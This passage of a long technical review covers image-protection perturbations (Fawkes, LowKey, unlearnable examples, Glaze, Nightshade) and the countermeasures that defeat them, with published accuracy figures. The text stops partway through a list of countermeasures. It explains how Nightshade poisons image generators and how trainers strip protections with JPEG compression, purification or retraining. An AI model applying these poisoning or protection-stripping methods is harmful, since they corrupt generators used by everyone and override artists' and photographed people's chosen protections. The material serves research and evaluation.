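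The claim that faces change slowly is well supported, at least over a decade. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 can reliably recognize that person at 30. The argument would be weaker for data that loses its value within months, because the trainer might not have time to wait.

The argument assumes only that future extractors will respond differently to the particular perturbations already on the collected photos, not that they will resist perturbations in general. CLIP, for example, is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the researchers note that a new tool could be designed to defeat it. That tool would help only with new photos, and only until another model appeared. The argument still rests on a forecast, because the researchers have no proof that every perturbation eventually fails. LowKey's success against MagFace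 shows that a newer model isn't always enough to defeat a perturbation.

The many-round game also doesn't account for how long a perturbation works, so one that holds for six years and one that holds for six weeks both count as losses. Someone who needs to go unrecognized at a protest next month might value six years of protection. But a company that stored pictures of the protest could search them again after its system improved, so the delay protects people only where nobody keeps the pictures.

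Secret randomness for each user might prevent an adaptive trainer from applying what it learned from one person's photos to another's. The variety already in Fawkes didn't do this. The program picks a stranger's photo at random for each picture, and its makers expected the resulting differences to make the perturbations hard to detect or remove, but the detector and the retrained extractor both worked well despite them.

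Even if the perturbation method stayed secret, a trainer could get around it without studying the perturbation, by waiting for a feature extractor that happens not to react to it.

*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) supports the value of variety in a related problem. It studies a tracker who starts with one photo of a person, searches the web for more, and adds each recognized photo to the reference set, which makes the next one easier to find. This method defeated existing protections almost completely, and one leading tool kept fewer than 20% of a person's photos from being recognized. Fan and colleagues suspected that the protected photos were too similar to one another. Their own tool makes each new picture unlike the earlier ones, and it raised the protection rate by more than 40%. However, those photos also stay online, and a tracker can search them again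 with a newer model.

### The tool makers' answer

The Chicago group did face an arms race for a while. Early in 2021, Microsoft Azure stopped misidentifying people protected by Fawkes. In May, NDTV quoted Emily Wenger, one of the tool's makers, as saying, "We don't know what happened." An update made Fawkes work against Azure again, and she called the contest "another cat-and-mouse arms race."

Wenger was right that an update can restore protection for photos nobody has collected yet, and the many-round game allows for that. But the update did not protect photos that people had perturbed with the earlier version, and the 6% result suggests that those photos were enough to identify the people in them.

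Zhao gave people with clean photos online a different answer, saying that cloaked photos would outnumber the clean ones over time. Wenger and colleagues expressed a similar hope in their survey, writing that adding perturbed photos to a database could slowly disguise a person's true features. This could work against a system that learns one overall representation of a person from many photos, but it works badly against one that looks for the single closest match.

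By the end of 2021, though, they conceded most of the point in their survey. None of the tools they reviewed offered strong protection against systems that keep improving, and they wrote that a company that keeps adapting might always, or eventually, win against such tools. They saw more promise in perturbations with mathematical guarantees, and in having photo-sharing sites protect everyone's pictures and block bulk copying.

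The remaining argument for perturbing photos was the one the group made in 2020, when it described Fawkes as a hurdle that would make recognizing people without their consent harder and more expensive. Paid CAPTCHA solving shows that a small cost can deter an attacker who has to pay it on every attempt. But a trainer pays only once to retrain an extractor on a tool's output, and that covers everyone who used the tool. In the experiment, retraining took perturbed photos of at most 265 people.

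### False reassurance and the case for law

Protection that fails can leave people worse off than no protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe users who put their photos online only because they trust the tool, which gives the trainer pictures it would not otherwise have had. The researchers didn't survey users, so the number of such people is unknown. At the time, though, Shawn Shan, co-creator of Fawkes, told people with many clean photos online that they could improve their protection by releasing even more pictures of themselves, all cloaked. Cherepanova and colleagues found that, on full-size photos, LowKey protected people better when there were fewer photos to match against. With five reference photos per person instead of about 17, the share of people who appeared among Amazon's 50 closest matches fell from 32.5% to 11%, and they suggested uploading new profile pictures less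 often.

Fawkes had more than 840,000 downloads by early May 2022, and its makers last updated it that month. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) still recommended it, while cautioning that its effect on modern systems was unclear. The article suggested that readers upload a cloaked photo and the original to a chatbot and ask whether they show the same person. This test can show that the cloak misleads one current model, but not whether a company with the same photo could identify the person next year.

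Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people's only hope is legislation restricting facial recognition. One reason, which they don't state but which follows from their game, is that a law can apply to photos a company has already copied. Unlike a perturbation, it can therefore act after the trainer has moved.

Wenger doubted that law would be enough. "Tools like Fawkes fill that gap," she said in a UChicago CS article, meaning the gap between what the law allows and what people want. A later ICLR commentary, *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, took a middle position. It recalled that the paper's reviewers had been reluctant to accept such a final verdict, and it favored a temporary technical measure because legislation is slow and differs between countries. Such a measure protects only against companies that haven't yet adapted, and its users can't know which ones have.

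## 2021 to 2026: unlearnable examples, their defeats and their repairs

Fawkes and LowKey corrupt the reference photos that a finished face recognizer uses for comparison. Unlearnable examples are meant to disrupt the earlier step of training a model. Huang and colleagues introduced them in January 2021, and most later work on protecting pictures from classifiers either attacks their method or repairs it. Nearly all of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 pictures for training. A model that guesses at random scores 10%.

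### How error-minimizing noise works

An adversarial example raises a model's loss. Huang and colleagues looked for small changes that lower it, and called them error-minimizing noise. They solve

min over θ of (1/n) · Σ [ min over δᵢ of loss( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The outer minimization is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ. The inner one is new. For each picture xᵢ, it picks the perturbation δᵢ that makes the label yᵢ easiest to predict. The owner's program alternates between the two:

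1. Train a surrogate model for a few steps on the perturbed pictures (ten steps for CIFAR-10).
2. Hold the model fixed. For each picture, nudge every pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut off any change beyond the limit. Repeat this 20 times, moving a tenth of the limit each time.
3. Measure how often the surrogate gets the perturbed pictures wrong. If it still does so at least 1% of the time, go back to step 1.

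The surrogate gets only a little training in each round, so that the noise does most of the work of lowering the loss.

Training changes a model in proportion to its mistakes, so a picture with a loss near zero barely changes it. With the usual loss for classifiers, a picture's effect on the parameters scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. If the model gives a clean picture of a ship the correct label with probability 0.6, this factor is 0.4. If noise raises the probability to 0.999, the factor drops to 0.001, and the effect is 400 times weaker. The model then learns almost nothing from the picture about what ships look like.

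Suppose a trainer collects 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and ear shape is enough to classify 900 of them correctly. The photographs' owner has added one faint mark to every cat photograph and a different one to every dog photograph. A model that can use only one cue would make 100 mistakes with ear shape and none with the marks, so training settles on the marks and the trainer sees a perfect score. On 1,000 new photographs without marks, the model can only guess and gets about 500 right, whereas a model that had used ear shape would get about 900.

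Real networks can combine cues, so they may still learn some of the images' actual content. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, scored 94.95% on clean test images after training on the ordinary version of CIFAR-10 and 16.42% after training on the protected version. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.50% to 3.95%.

Those figures are for class-wise noise, where every picture in a class gets the same perturbation, as in the example. Huang and colleagues also made sample-wise noise, which differs for each picture and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 19.93%. Class-wise noise is quicker to make, but they warned that it is easier to expose. Even random class-wise noise prevents a network from learning, though a trainer can get around it by stopping early, after about 15 of the 60 passes through the data. Error-minimizing noise remained effective throughout training.

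Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested the shortcut explanation by adding perturbations from randomly chosen training pictures to clean test pictures. They then checked whether the model named the class that the perturbation came from. It did so 96% of the time with their own method, PIL, but only 18% of the time with a later, robust version of Huang's noise (described below), so a simple mark for each class can't explain how every method works.

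### When only some pictures carry the noise

The noise can look ineffective when a trainer mixes protected pictures with clean ones, because the clean pictures alone can produce a high score. When Huang and colleagues protected 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise, the model scored 86.85%. A model trained on only the clean 20% scored 84.30%, so the 40,000 protected pictures added about two and a half points. That small gain is close to what an owner wants.

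Liu and colleagues explain the result with a short calculation. Let α be the protected share of the data, η the step size, and ∇L the direction in which a loss rises fastest. They assume that the clean and protected pictures pull the parameters in perpendicular directions, and their measurements support this. One training step then changes the loss on clean pictures by

−η · (1 − α) · ‖∇L_clean‖²

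The protected pictures slow the model's progress on clean ones but don't push it in a wrong direction. In the experiments, adding 45,000 protected pictures helped a model less than adding 5,000 clean ones did.

The same limit applies to faces. Huang and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in a training set of 10,575 people. The finished model recognized those 50 in only 16% of clean photos, against 86% for everyone else. But when they used the model to check whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the 50, because it had learned to extract facial features from photos of the other 10,525 people. The protection would therefore have little effect on a company that adds people to a finished recognizer.

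### Adversarial training and the robust repair

Adversarial training, the first serious countermeasure, appeared in the same paper as the noise. At each step, the trainer finds the small change to each picture that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed picture. A faint mark becomes an unreliable cue because another change of the same size can cancel it. Huang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on protected CIFAR-10 to 85%. Tripling the noise's strength lowered that only to 79%.

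Adversarial training takes about eight times the computation of ordinary training when each change is found in seven steps, as Liu and colleagues did. It also lowers accuracy on any data. At their standard strength, their adversarially trained model scored 80.59% on clean CIFAR-10 and 79.25% on PIL's protected version. The trainer lost about 12 points compared with ordinary training on clean data, but only about one of those points was due to the perturbation. Liu and colleagues call the extra computation "a practical victory" for PIL, but concede that, because protected pictures still show their subject, "there will always be ways for models to relearn from them".

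The repair came 14 months after the noise, in March 2022. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's worst change ρ:

min over θ, min over δ, max over ρ of loss( f_θ(x + δ + ρ), y )

Solving three nested problems is slow. Liu and colleagues measured about 15 hours to make robust noise for CIFAR-10, compared with under half an hour for the original noise.

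*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the original noise and the robust noise against adversarial training. ResNet-18 reached 69.7% accuracy on the original noise and 59.1% on the robust noise. VGG-19, an older network design, reached 65.6% and 63.5%. Both kinds of noise were designed against ResNet-18, and the repair lowered accuracy by about ten points on that network but only two on VGG-19. A later repair, stable error-minimizing noise, replaces the worst-case change with random ones, which are quicker to compute. It held ResNet-18 to 32.4%, but VGG-19 reached 65.0%, about the same as with no repair.

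### Compression, grayscale and harsher augmentation

Compression does more damage to the noise with far less computation. JPEG, the common picture format, saves space by storing fine detail less precisely, and much of the noise is fine detail. In Image Shortcut Squeezing, a method from January 2023, the trainer saves each picture as a low-quality JPEG before training or converts it to grayscale, which removes noise that relies on color.

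Liu and colleagues tested both grayscale conversion and JPEG compression. When the training pictures contained error-minimizing noise, grayscale raised accuracy from 24.8% to 89.2%, slightly above the 88.8% reached with clean grayscale pictures. With robust noise, accuracy recovered to only 69.4% in grayscale but to 82.8% under heavy JPEG compression. Heavy compression also lowered accuracy with clean pictures from 91.5% to 83.9%.

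Harsher augmentation is another approach. Trainers routinely augment their data by flipping, cropping or recoloring each picture at random so that the model doesn't memorize it. UEraser, from March 2023, makes several strongly altered copies of each picture and trains the model on the copy with the highest loss, which is probably the one whose shortcut is most damaged. It does this only in a first stage, because one altered copy per picture is enough once the model no longer relies on the shortcut.

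Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tested UEraser against six protections published between 2019 and 2023. They used the harsh stage for 50 passes through the data and the milder one for 150. Accuracy was between 83.9% and 90.2% on all six, compared with 91.9% on clean pictures. Owners have responded with noise that survives augmentation. Zhang and colleagues list one such method, Armor, published in 2026.

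### Projection, purification and detection

In May 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed removing the noise by projection. The trainer first fits a linear model, which only multiplies pixel values by weights and adds them up. Such a model can't learn much about frogs or ships, so what it learns best is the planted pattern. If the columns of Q are the directions in its weights, the trainer replaces each picture x with

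x − Q · Qᵀ · x

For ten classes, this removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a person would hardly notice the change. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy from 22.7% to 89.7% on a protection designed so that a linear model could separate the classes. On autoregressive noise, which lacks that weakness, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 29.5%.

Purification relies on a second network that has learned what ordinary pictures look like. One type, a diffusion model, learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The trainer adds enough random noise to hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model removes both. ECLIPSE, a 2024 method of this kind, raised the accuracy of models trained on pictures with error-minimizing noise from 18.3% to 82.1%. Another type of network compresses each picture and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Cai, Xu and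 colleagues (2026) report in *FUSE* that D-VAE, a method of this type, reached 91.4% on the same noise, compared with 93.3% for training on clean pictures.

A trainer can also use the linear model to detect protection. The model fits ordinary photographs poorly, so a set that it fits almost perfectly is suspicious. Individual protected photographs can be detected too, because their loss falls unusually low early in training. Cai and colleagues found that a 2024 countermeasure based on detection raised the accuracy of models trained on images with error-minimizing noise to 88.0%.

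### Convolution-based noise, and how long each repair lasted

Convolution-based noise, introduced in March 2023, needs no surrogate model. The owner gives each class its own small filter, a rule for mixing neighboring pixels, and applies it to every picture in the class. This gives the class a characteristic slight blur, which a network learns easily and which survives JPEG compression fairly well. In November 2023 a countermeasure called COIN scrambled the blur by mixing neighboring pixels at random.

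The table shows how a ResNet-18 did on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures in Wang and colleagues' experiments. DUNE is their own method.

| Trainer's countermeasure | Error-minimizing | Robust | Convolution-based | Stable | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 25.8% | 25.5% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial training | 69.7% | 59.1% | 49.3% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| Harsh augmentation (UEraser) | 82.1% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 39.3% | 19.6% |
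| Projection | 64.4% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Grayscale | 89.1% | 66.2% | 22.9% | 31.9% | 10.2% |
| JPEG compression | 78.9% | 81.0% | 43.3% | 81.6% | 28.9% |
| Diffusion purification (ECLIPSE) | 82.1% | 82.1% | 34.2% | 85.8% | 57.5% |
| Random pixel mixing (COIN) | 19.5% | 32.1% | 72.0% | 24.2% | 19.2% |

Wang and colleagues rank the protections by their column averages, which are 23.3% for DUNE and 39.6% for convolution-based noise. The highest number in each column matters more to a trainer, because one with a few hundred clean labeled pictures can try every countermeasure and keep the best. That number is 72% to 89% for the four older protections and 57.5% for DUNE.

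Convolution-based noise does best of the four older methods partly because its designers set no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the usual 8/255, a model with no special countermeasure scored 87.5%.

The next table counts from the month when researchers first posted each method.

| Protection | Posted | What defeated it | Posted | Accuracy after | Time the protection held |
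|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | January 2021 | Adversarial training | January 2021 | 85% | None |
| Robust noise | March 2022 | JPEG compression | January 2023 | 81% | 10 months |
| Convolution-based noise | March 2023 | Random pixel mixing | November 2023 | 72% | 8 months |
| Stable noise | November 2023 | JPEG compression | January 2023 | 82% | None |

Stable noise was vulnerable to a countermeasure that was already ten months old. It was designed mainly to resist adversarial training, which a trainer didn't have to use. These defenses were defeated sooner than a typical text CAPTCHA, which lasted roughly two years, but the times show only how quickly researchers published a defeat. Nobody knows whether a company used any of these methods.

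In their 2025 survey, Li, Chen and colleagues contrast unlearnable data, whose damage they describe as often irrevocable, with backdoors, which a trainer can often remove. The damage may be irrevocable for a model already trained on protected pictures, but a trainer who still has the pictures can clean them and train a new model.

### Starting from a pretrained model

All the results so far come from networks that begin training with random parameters. In practice, trainers usually fine-tune, meaning they take a model already trained on a large collection and continue training it on their own data. Li, Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning in *When Priors Backfire*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

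| Training data | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 84.10% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 74.46% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 61.82% |
| Linearly separable noise | 54.20% |
| Game-based noise | 23.17% |
| BAIT, their own method | 14.40% |

Error-minimizing noise lowers the same network design's accuracy to about 16% when training starts from random parameters. A pretrained model already has features for wheels, fur and wings, so it can lower its loss quickly using real content and no longer learns the planted pattern first. When the researchers tested this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise worked better with each replacement. Making the noise against a pretrained surrogate lowered accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

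This matters for the photographer in the opening section because a trainer who doesn't know about the protection will fine-tune anyway, to save time and use fewer labels.

The experiment probably understates how well such a trainer would do, because its fine-tuning was not very effective. The fine-tuned model scored only 84.10% on clean pictures, while Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 94.95% from random parameters. Stronger pretrained models also resisted the noise better. Some vision transformers, a newer type of network, kept more than 90% accuracy on transferable unlearnable examples.

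BAIT stands for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets". It has two levels, where i and j are different classes and each class has its own perturbation δ:

- Inner level: train a pretrained surrogate on pictures of class i with perturbation δⁱ and the correct label i.
- Outer level: adjust δʲ so that a picture of class i carrying δʲ gets the label j.

For example, a picture of a car with the "dog" perturbation must be classified as a dog. A perturbation that passes this test is strong enough to override the picture's content, so a model that later trains on dogs carrying the dog perturbation will learn the perturbation first. The program starts with wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one, then uses random ones and finally the least similar. With only the easy classes, accuracy stayed at 23.68%.

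Li and colleagues compared BAIT with six earlier protections on four pretrained network designs, and BAIT gave the lowest accuracy every time. They also tested it against three common augmentations and nine levels of JPEG compression. Accuracy stayed at or below 21.1% with the augmentations. Compression did little until the heaviest level, where accuracy jumped to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean pictures compressed to the same level. The researchers discount that result because such heavy compression leaves visible flaws, but a trainer only needs pictures that a model can learn from.

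No later paper seems to have reported breaking BAIT, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to break, because newer work on both sides has mostly left it out. Wang and colleagues tested 12 earlier protections and Dang and colleagues tested six, but neither group included BAIT. Cai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on BAIT, left it out of their main comparisons. Adversarial training, projection and diffusion purification are the obvious tests to run next.

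These protections are even less effective against a stronger pretrained model. Cai and colleagues used CLIP, the general image model that also got past LowKey. Before any training on CIFAR-10, it labeled 79.2% of the test pictures correctly. Fine-tuning its last layers on clean CIFAR-10 pictures raised that to 90.5%. Fine-tuning them on pictures with error-minimizing noise raised it to 90.2%, and the results for each of four other protections were between 89.6% and 90.5%.

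The researchers' own protection, FUSE, did best, holding the model's score to 86.2%, which they present as evidence that it affects models like CLIP. An owner cares more about how much the model gained from the pictures. It had scored 79.2% before seeing them, so the trainer still got 7 of the 11 points that clean pictures would have given.

### What the certified approaches prove

Every repair described so far rests on tests against known countermeasures. Two groups have tried to prove something about countermeasures that nobody has tried.

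*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (NDSS 2025) gives an upper limit on how accurate a model trained on the protected data can be on clean data. *DiffUE* (2026), which introduces a newer protection, classes it as a certification framework with formal guarantees. The limit is calculated by repeatedly adding random noise to a surrogate model's parameters and measuring the accuracy of the resulting models. It holds, with a stated probability, for models whose parameters lie within a certain distance of the surrogate's. The parameters of a model with a different network design can't be compared with the surrogate's in this way, and a model trained from a pretrained one may end up far outside that distance.

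Cai and colleagues tested the certified protection against a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from a picture and keeps the broad shapes. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on the certified pictures scored 2.6%. When trained on filtered versions of the same pictures, it scored 56.2%, compared with 63.2% for filtered clean pictures. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because filtering leads to a model that the theorem doesn't cover.

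The other group aimed for a guarantee that holds "regardless of the training algorithm". Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, work with the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier:

average over pictures x of [ 1 − (probability of the most likely label given x) ]

If 70 of every 100 indistinguishable pictures show wolves and 30 show huskies, the lowest possible error rate on them is 30%, achieved by always answering "wolf". This minimum is called the Bayes error. The method estimates each picture's label probabilities from similar pictures, then changes all the pictures, within the allowed limit, to raise the estimated Bayes error.

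The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It guarantees only that, with small enough steps, the changes don't lower the estimated Bayes error. In a toy example with two-dimensional points, the error rose by 28%, to about 18%.

There are two further gaps. The first is between the estimate and the true Bayes error. The paper bounds the difference by an expression of the form

C₂ · σ² + C₁ / ( √n · σ^(d/2) )

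Here n is the number of pictures, d is the number of values in each, σ sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar, and the C's are constants. The first term is small only if σ is small. But d is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so with σ at one half, the second term contains a factor of 2 to the power 1,536. No collection of pictures is large enough to offset that, so the bound is not useful for real photographs.

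The second gap is between protected and clean pictures. The Bayes error limits how well anyone can label the protected pictures, but the owner wants the model to fail on clean ones, and a high Bayes error doesn't guarantee that. If someone randomly mislabels 30% of a large collection, no classifier can match those labels more than about 70% of the time, yet a model trained on the collection can still learn to label new pictures well.

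The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Zhang, Sun and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and protected CIFAR-10 pictures. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy, adding error-minimizing pictures raised this to 92.51%, and adding their own protected pictures lowered it to 69.68%. Their pictures therefore harm the model, whereas earlier protections only make pictures nearly useless for training. A trainer who notices the harm will discard the protected pictures and return to 91.16%, which suits the owner just as well because the pictures go unused.

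### The newest work on both sides

Four protections published in 2026 lead the field, and each resists most of the countermeasures its makers tried. PIL, from January, uses a linear surrogate and takes about 41 seconds to protect CIFAR-10. BAIT is meant to counter pretraining. FUSE, from June, spreads its noise over broad shapes and fine detail. While creating the noise, it repeatedly removes random bands of detail, so the noise must work with whatever remains. DUNE combines ordinary noise with a slight tint that is the same for every picture in a class and that compression can't easily remove.

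For each protection, the table gives the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy that a ResNet-18 reached in some of the makers' own tests. The last column gives the accuracy with clean pictures under the same countermeasure.

| Protection | No countermeasure | Most effective countermeasure listed | Accuracy | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | 12.9% | Adversarial training, limit 4/255 | 83.4% | 86.4% |
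| BAIT (pretrained model) | 14.4% | Heaviest JPEG compression | 68.1% | 74.0% |
| DUNE | 13.3% | Color normalization, then JPEG | 68.0% | Not given |
| FUSE | 9.4% | Low-pass filter and heaviest JPEG | 54.6% | 82.2% |

DUNE's result shows how much it helps a trainer to know the protection. JPEG compression alone got a trainer to 28.9% accuracy. Adding color normalization, which removes a constant tint by rescaling each picture's red, green and blue values to a standard average, raised that to 68.0%. Wang and colleagues stress that older protections allowed about 80% under the same treatment, so DUNE does resist it better. But the treatment combines two standard operations, and a trainer who had read the paper could quickly think of it.

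FUSE has the best record on small networks. Models trained on data it protects reached only 10.8% accuracy with adversarial training, which defeats most other methods, and 12.2% with D-VAE. However, its makers chose all of these tests, and the countermeasures date from before FUSE. Robust and stable noise also looked strong when their makers published them.

Dang and colleagues published the most recent countermeasure in October 2026. Their program searches up to 18 picture operations, such as shearing, blurring and changing colors, for a combination that raises a surrogate model's loss on protected pictures. It reached 80.0% on error-minimizing noise. UEraser, which is more than three years older, reached 83.9% in the same test and also did better on the other five protections.

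The program also did badly when the protection changed. A combination it found using error-minimizing noise got only 22.1% on autoregressive noise, where UEraser got 89.4%. The researchers think this is because the two kinds of noise plant different kinds of pattern. A trainer who collects pictures from the web will probably meet many protections at once, so a blunt countermeasure that works on most of them is more useful than a precise one. No one, including Dang's group, seems to have tried such countermeasures on FUSE or DUNE.

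### How far results on small pictures reach

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and a complete training run on them takes minutes or hours. Testing 13 protections against seven countermeasures is therefore practical, but such tests leave out much of what a company would do.

Protection works on larger pictures, usually 100 classes of ImageNet, if the trainer takes no countermeasures. Huang and colleagues cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.5% to 2.7%, though they allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. Countermeasures work on these pictures too, and they narrow the gap between old and new protections. With harsh augmentation, Wang and colleagues' models reached 49.2% accuracy when trained on ImageNet pictures protected by DUNE and 53.4% on those protected by the 2021 noise. With the same countermeasure on CIFAR-10, the gap was more than 60 points.

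There is less evidence on models that learn from pictures with captions. Wang and colleagues trained one on Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs, and tested how often the model's first ten choices of caption for a picture included the right one. The rate was 22.7% with clean training pictures and 13.9% with pictures protected by DUNE. When the model chose pictures for a caption instead, the rate fell only from 18.5% to 16.7%. The model performed poorly even without the protection, so this test is weak evidence about large commercial systems.

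The standard experiment also gives the owner advantages that a photographer lacks. The owner protects the entire training set and knows which classes the trainer will use, and most of the networks start with random parameters. A photographer controls a tiny share of what a company collects and can't tell whether the company will label a picture "boat", "harbor" or "evening". Some methods don't need the exact classes. Huang and colleagues made class-wise noise from ImageNet, matched its classes to CIFAR-10's by eye, and still brought accuracy down to around 10%, though they knew which ten classes they had to match.

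Larger datasets make some countermeasures harder for the trainer to use. Adversarial training at eight times the normal computation is practical for 50,000 tiny pictures but would be hard to justify for billions of large ones, particularly if only a few carry a perturbation. Running a diffusion model over every picture would also take a lot of computation. Grayscale conversion and JPEG compression take almost none per picture, and fine-tuning a pretrained model usually takes less than training a new one. These lighter methods defeated most of the older protections. Image generators learn from captioned pictures in a different way, so conclusions about them need separate evidence.

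## 2023 to 2026: Glaze, Nightshade and artists' images

An image generator draws new pictures from a written prompt after training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Artists who post their work face two kinds of trainer. One is the company that builds the generator. The other is anyone who fine-tunes a finished generator on a single artist's pictures until it can draw new subjects in that artist's style, which researchers call style mimicry.

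Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that mimicking an artist's style took as few as 20 pictures and about 18 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The trainer captions each picture, including the artist's name, and fine-tunes an open generator such as Stable Diffusion on the captioned pictures. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

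Researchers from the Chicago group that made Fawkes surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down because of mimicry. Many of them find customers through the work they post, so staying offline costs them income.

### How Glaze shifts a style

A generator like Stable Diffusion uses a feature extractor to compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers. The generator learns to predict those numbers from the caption, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. A face recognizer's features hold mainly identity, so Fawkes could shift them a lot with a faint change to the picture. A generator's features have to hold everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions and colors. Fawkes and LowKey did badly against generators, even with highly visible changes, because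 most of their perturbation changed features unrelated to style.

Glaze concentrates the change on style in three steps:

1. It picks a target style, such as Van Gogh's oil painting, that differs clearly from the artist's own.
2. It has a generator redraw the artwork in the target style while keeping the subject and layout.
3. It searches for a small change δ that makes the original's features resemble those of the redrawn version.

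In symbols, the third step is

minimize distance( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), keeping the visible change below p

Here x is the artwork, Φ the feature extractor, Ω(x, T) the artwork redrawn in style T, and p a limit on how different the altered artwork may look from the original to a person. The original and the redrawn version show the same scene, so most of the difference between their features comes from style. A generator fine-tuned on the altered pictures learns to connect the artist's name with a blend of the two styles.

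To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues showed artists four original works next to four imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. The share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful" was about 4% with no protection, 93 to 94% with Glaze, and 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures carried the perturbation. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures altered at the strength used in this test, and about a third would have accepted plainly visible changes four times as strong.

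The group also tried to defeat its own tool. Protection stayed at 85% or more when they added noise to the pictures or compressed them, then repaired the results. It stayed above 88% when they retrained the feature extractor on Glaze's output, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done to beat Fawkes. A weakened perturbation often has no effect on a face recognizer, which has to pick one name, but it still shows in a generator's pictures because the output varies continuously. These ratings count an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, which is reasonable for an artist worried about lost sales. But the researchers also chose how the simulated trainer did the fine-tuning, and this choice turned out to matter a great deal.

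Glaze came out in March 2023 and had more than 740,000 downloads by June. Its makers told users that it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat the protection on pictures already posted.

### How Nightshade ties a picture to the wrong subject

Glaze is designed for trainers who use mostly protected pictures, so it does little against a company whose collection contains a few protected pictures among millions. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets such companies. Its method is poisoning in the full sense because it changes what the generator does for all its users.

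Nightshade relies on the fact that even a huge training collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures, uses the word "dog" in about 0.1% of its captions, and more than 92% of its nouns each appear in less than 0.04%. To change what a generator draws for "dog", an image owner only has to outweigh the dog pictures in the training data.

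Suppose the owner wants the prompt "dog" to produce cats. The program uses a generator to make typical photographs of cats. Then it takes a real photograph of a dog, with an ordinary caption, and searches for a small change that moves the photograph's features close to those of a generated cat. A person still sees a dog that matches its caption, but a generator trained on such pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with cat features. The poisoned pictures all change the model in a similar way, while the effects of ordinary dog pictures partly cancel because those pictures differ so much from one another.

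The researchers updated three pretrained generators with 100,000 new pictures each and trained a fourth from scratch on a million. About 100 Nightshade pictures were usually enough to corrupt what a generator drew for a word, and with 200 the generators drew the wrong thing more than 84% of the time. The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". A generator poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

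Using 100 poisoned pictures for each of 250 words made one generator worse on unrelated prompts than a system from 2017. Those 25,000 pictures were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so one picture in five was poisoned. Artists are unlikely to reach that share in a large company's collection.

The number of poisoned pictures needed also grows with the collection. In the generator trained from scratch, it was about 2% of the clean pictures related to the word. If that proportion holds for all of LAION-Aesthetic, the requirement varies enormously by subject:

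- "alien", with 0.012% of pictures related to it: about 1,400 poisoned pictures
- "portrait", with 3.28%: about 394,000

A coordinated group could manage the first number, but the second would take a very large campaign. Both would be higher if a company collected billions of pictures.

Shan and colleagues also tested several filters. Removing pictures that had unusually high loss or matched their captions poorly caught only 47% of the poisoned ones, and enough remained to damage the model. Writing new captions by machine didn't help much either, because the captioning program still labeled a poisoned picture of a dog as a dog. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days.

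### Four ways around the protection

*IMPRESS*, a 2023 method for removing Glaze, relied on automated scores, and the Chicago group objected that it worked poorly on living artists' work. Hönig, Rando and colleagues used human judges and included living artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024). Their colleagues included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had worked on the face-photo study. The team presented the paper at ICLR in 2025.

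They first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Glaze-protected art using a standard public script instead of the Chicago group's, without trying to get around the protection. Even so, the protection became much weaker. They then tried four countermeasures on three tools: Glaze, Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth, which was designed to prevent faked pictures of a person.

- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to each picture before training.
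- DiffPure adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it, the approach that other researchers used to purify classifier data.
- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then runs an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
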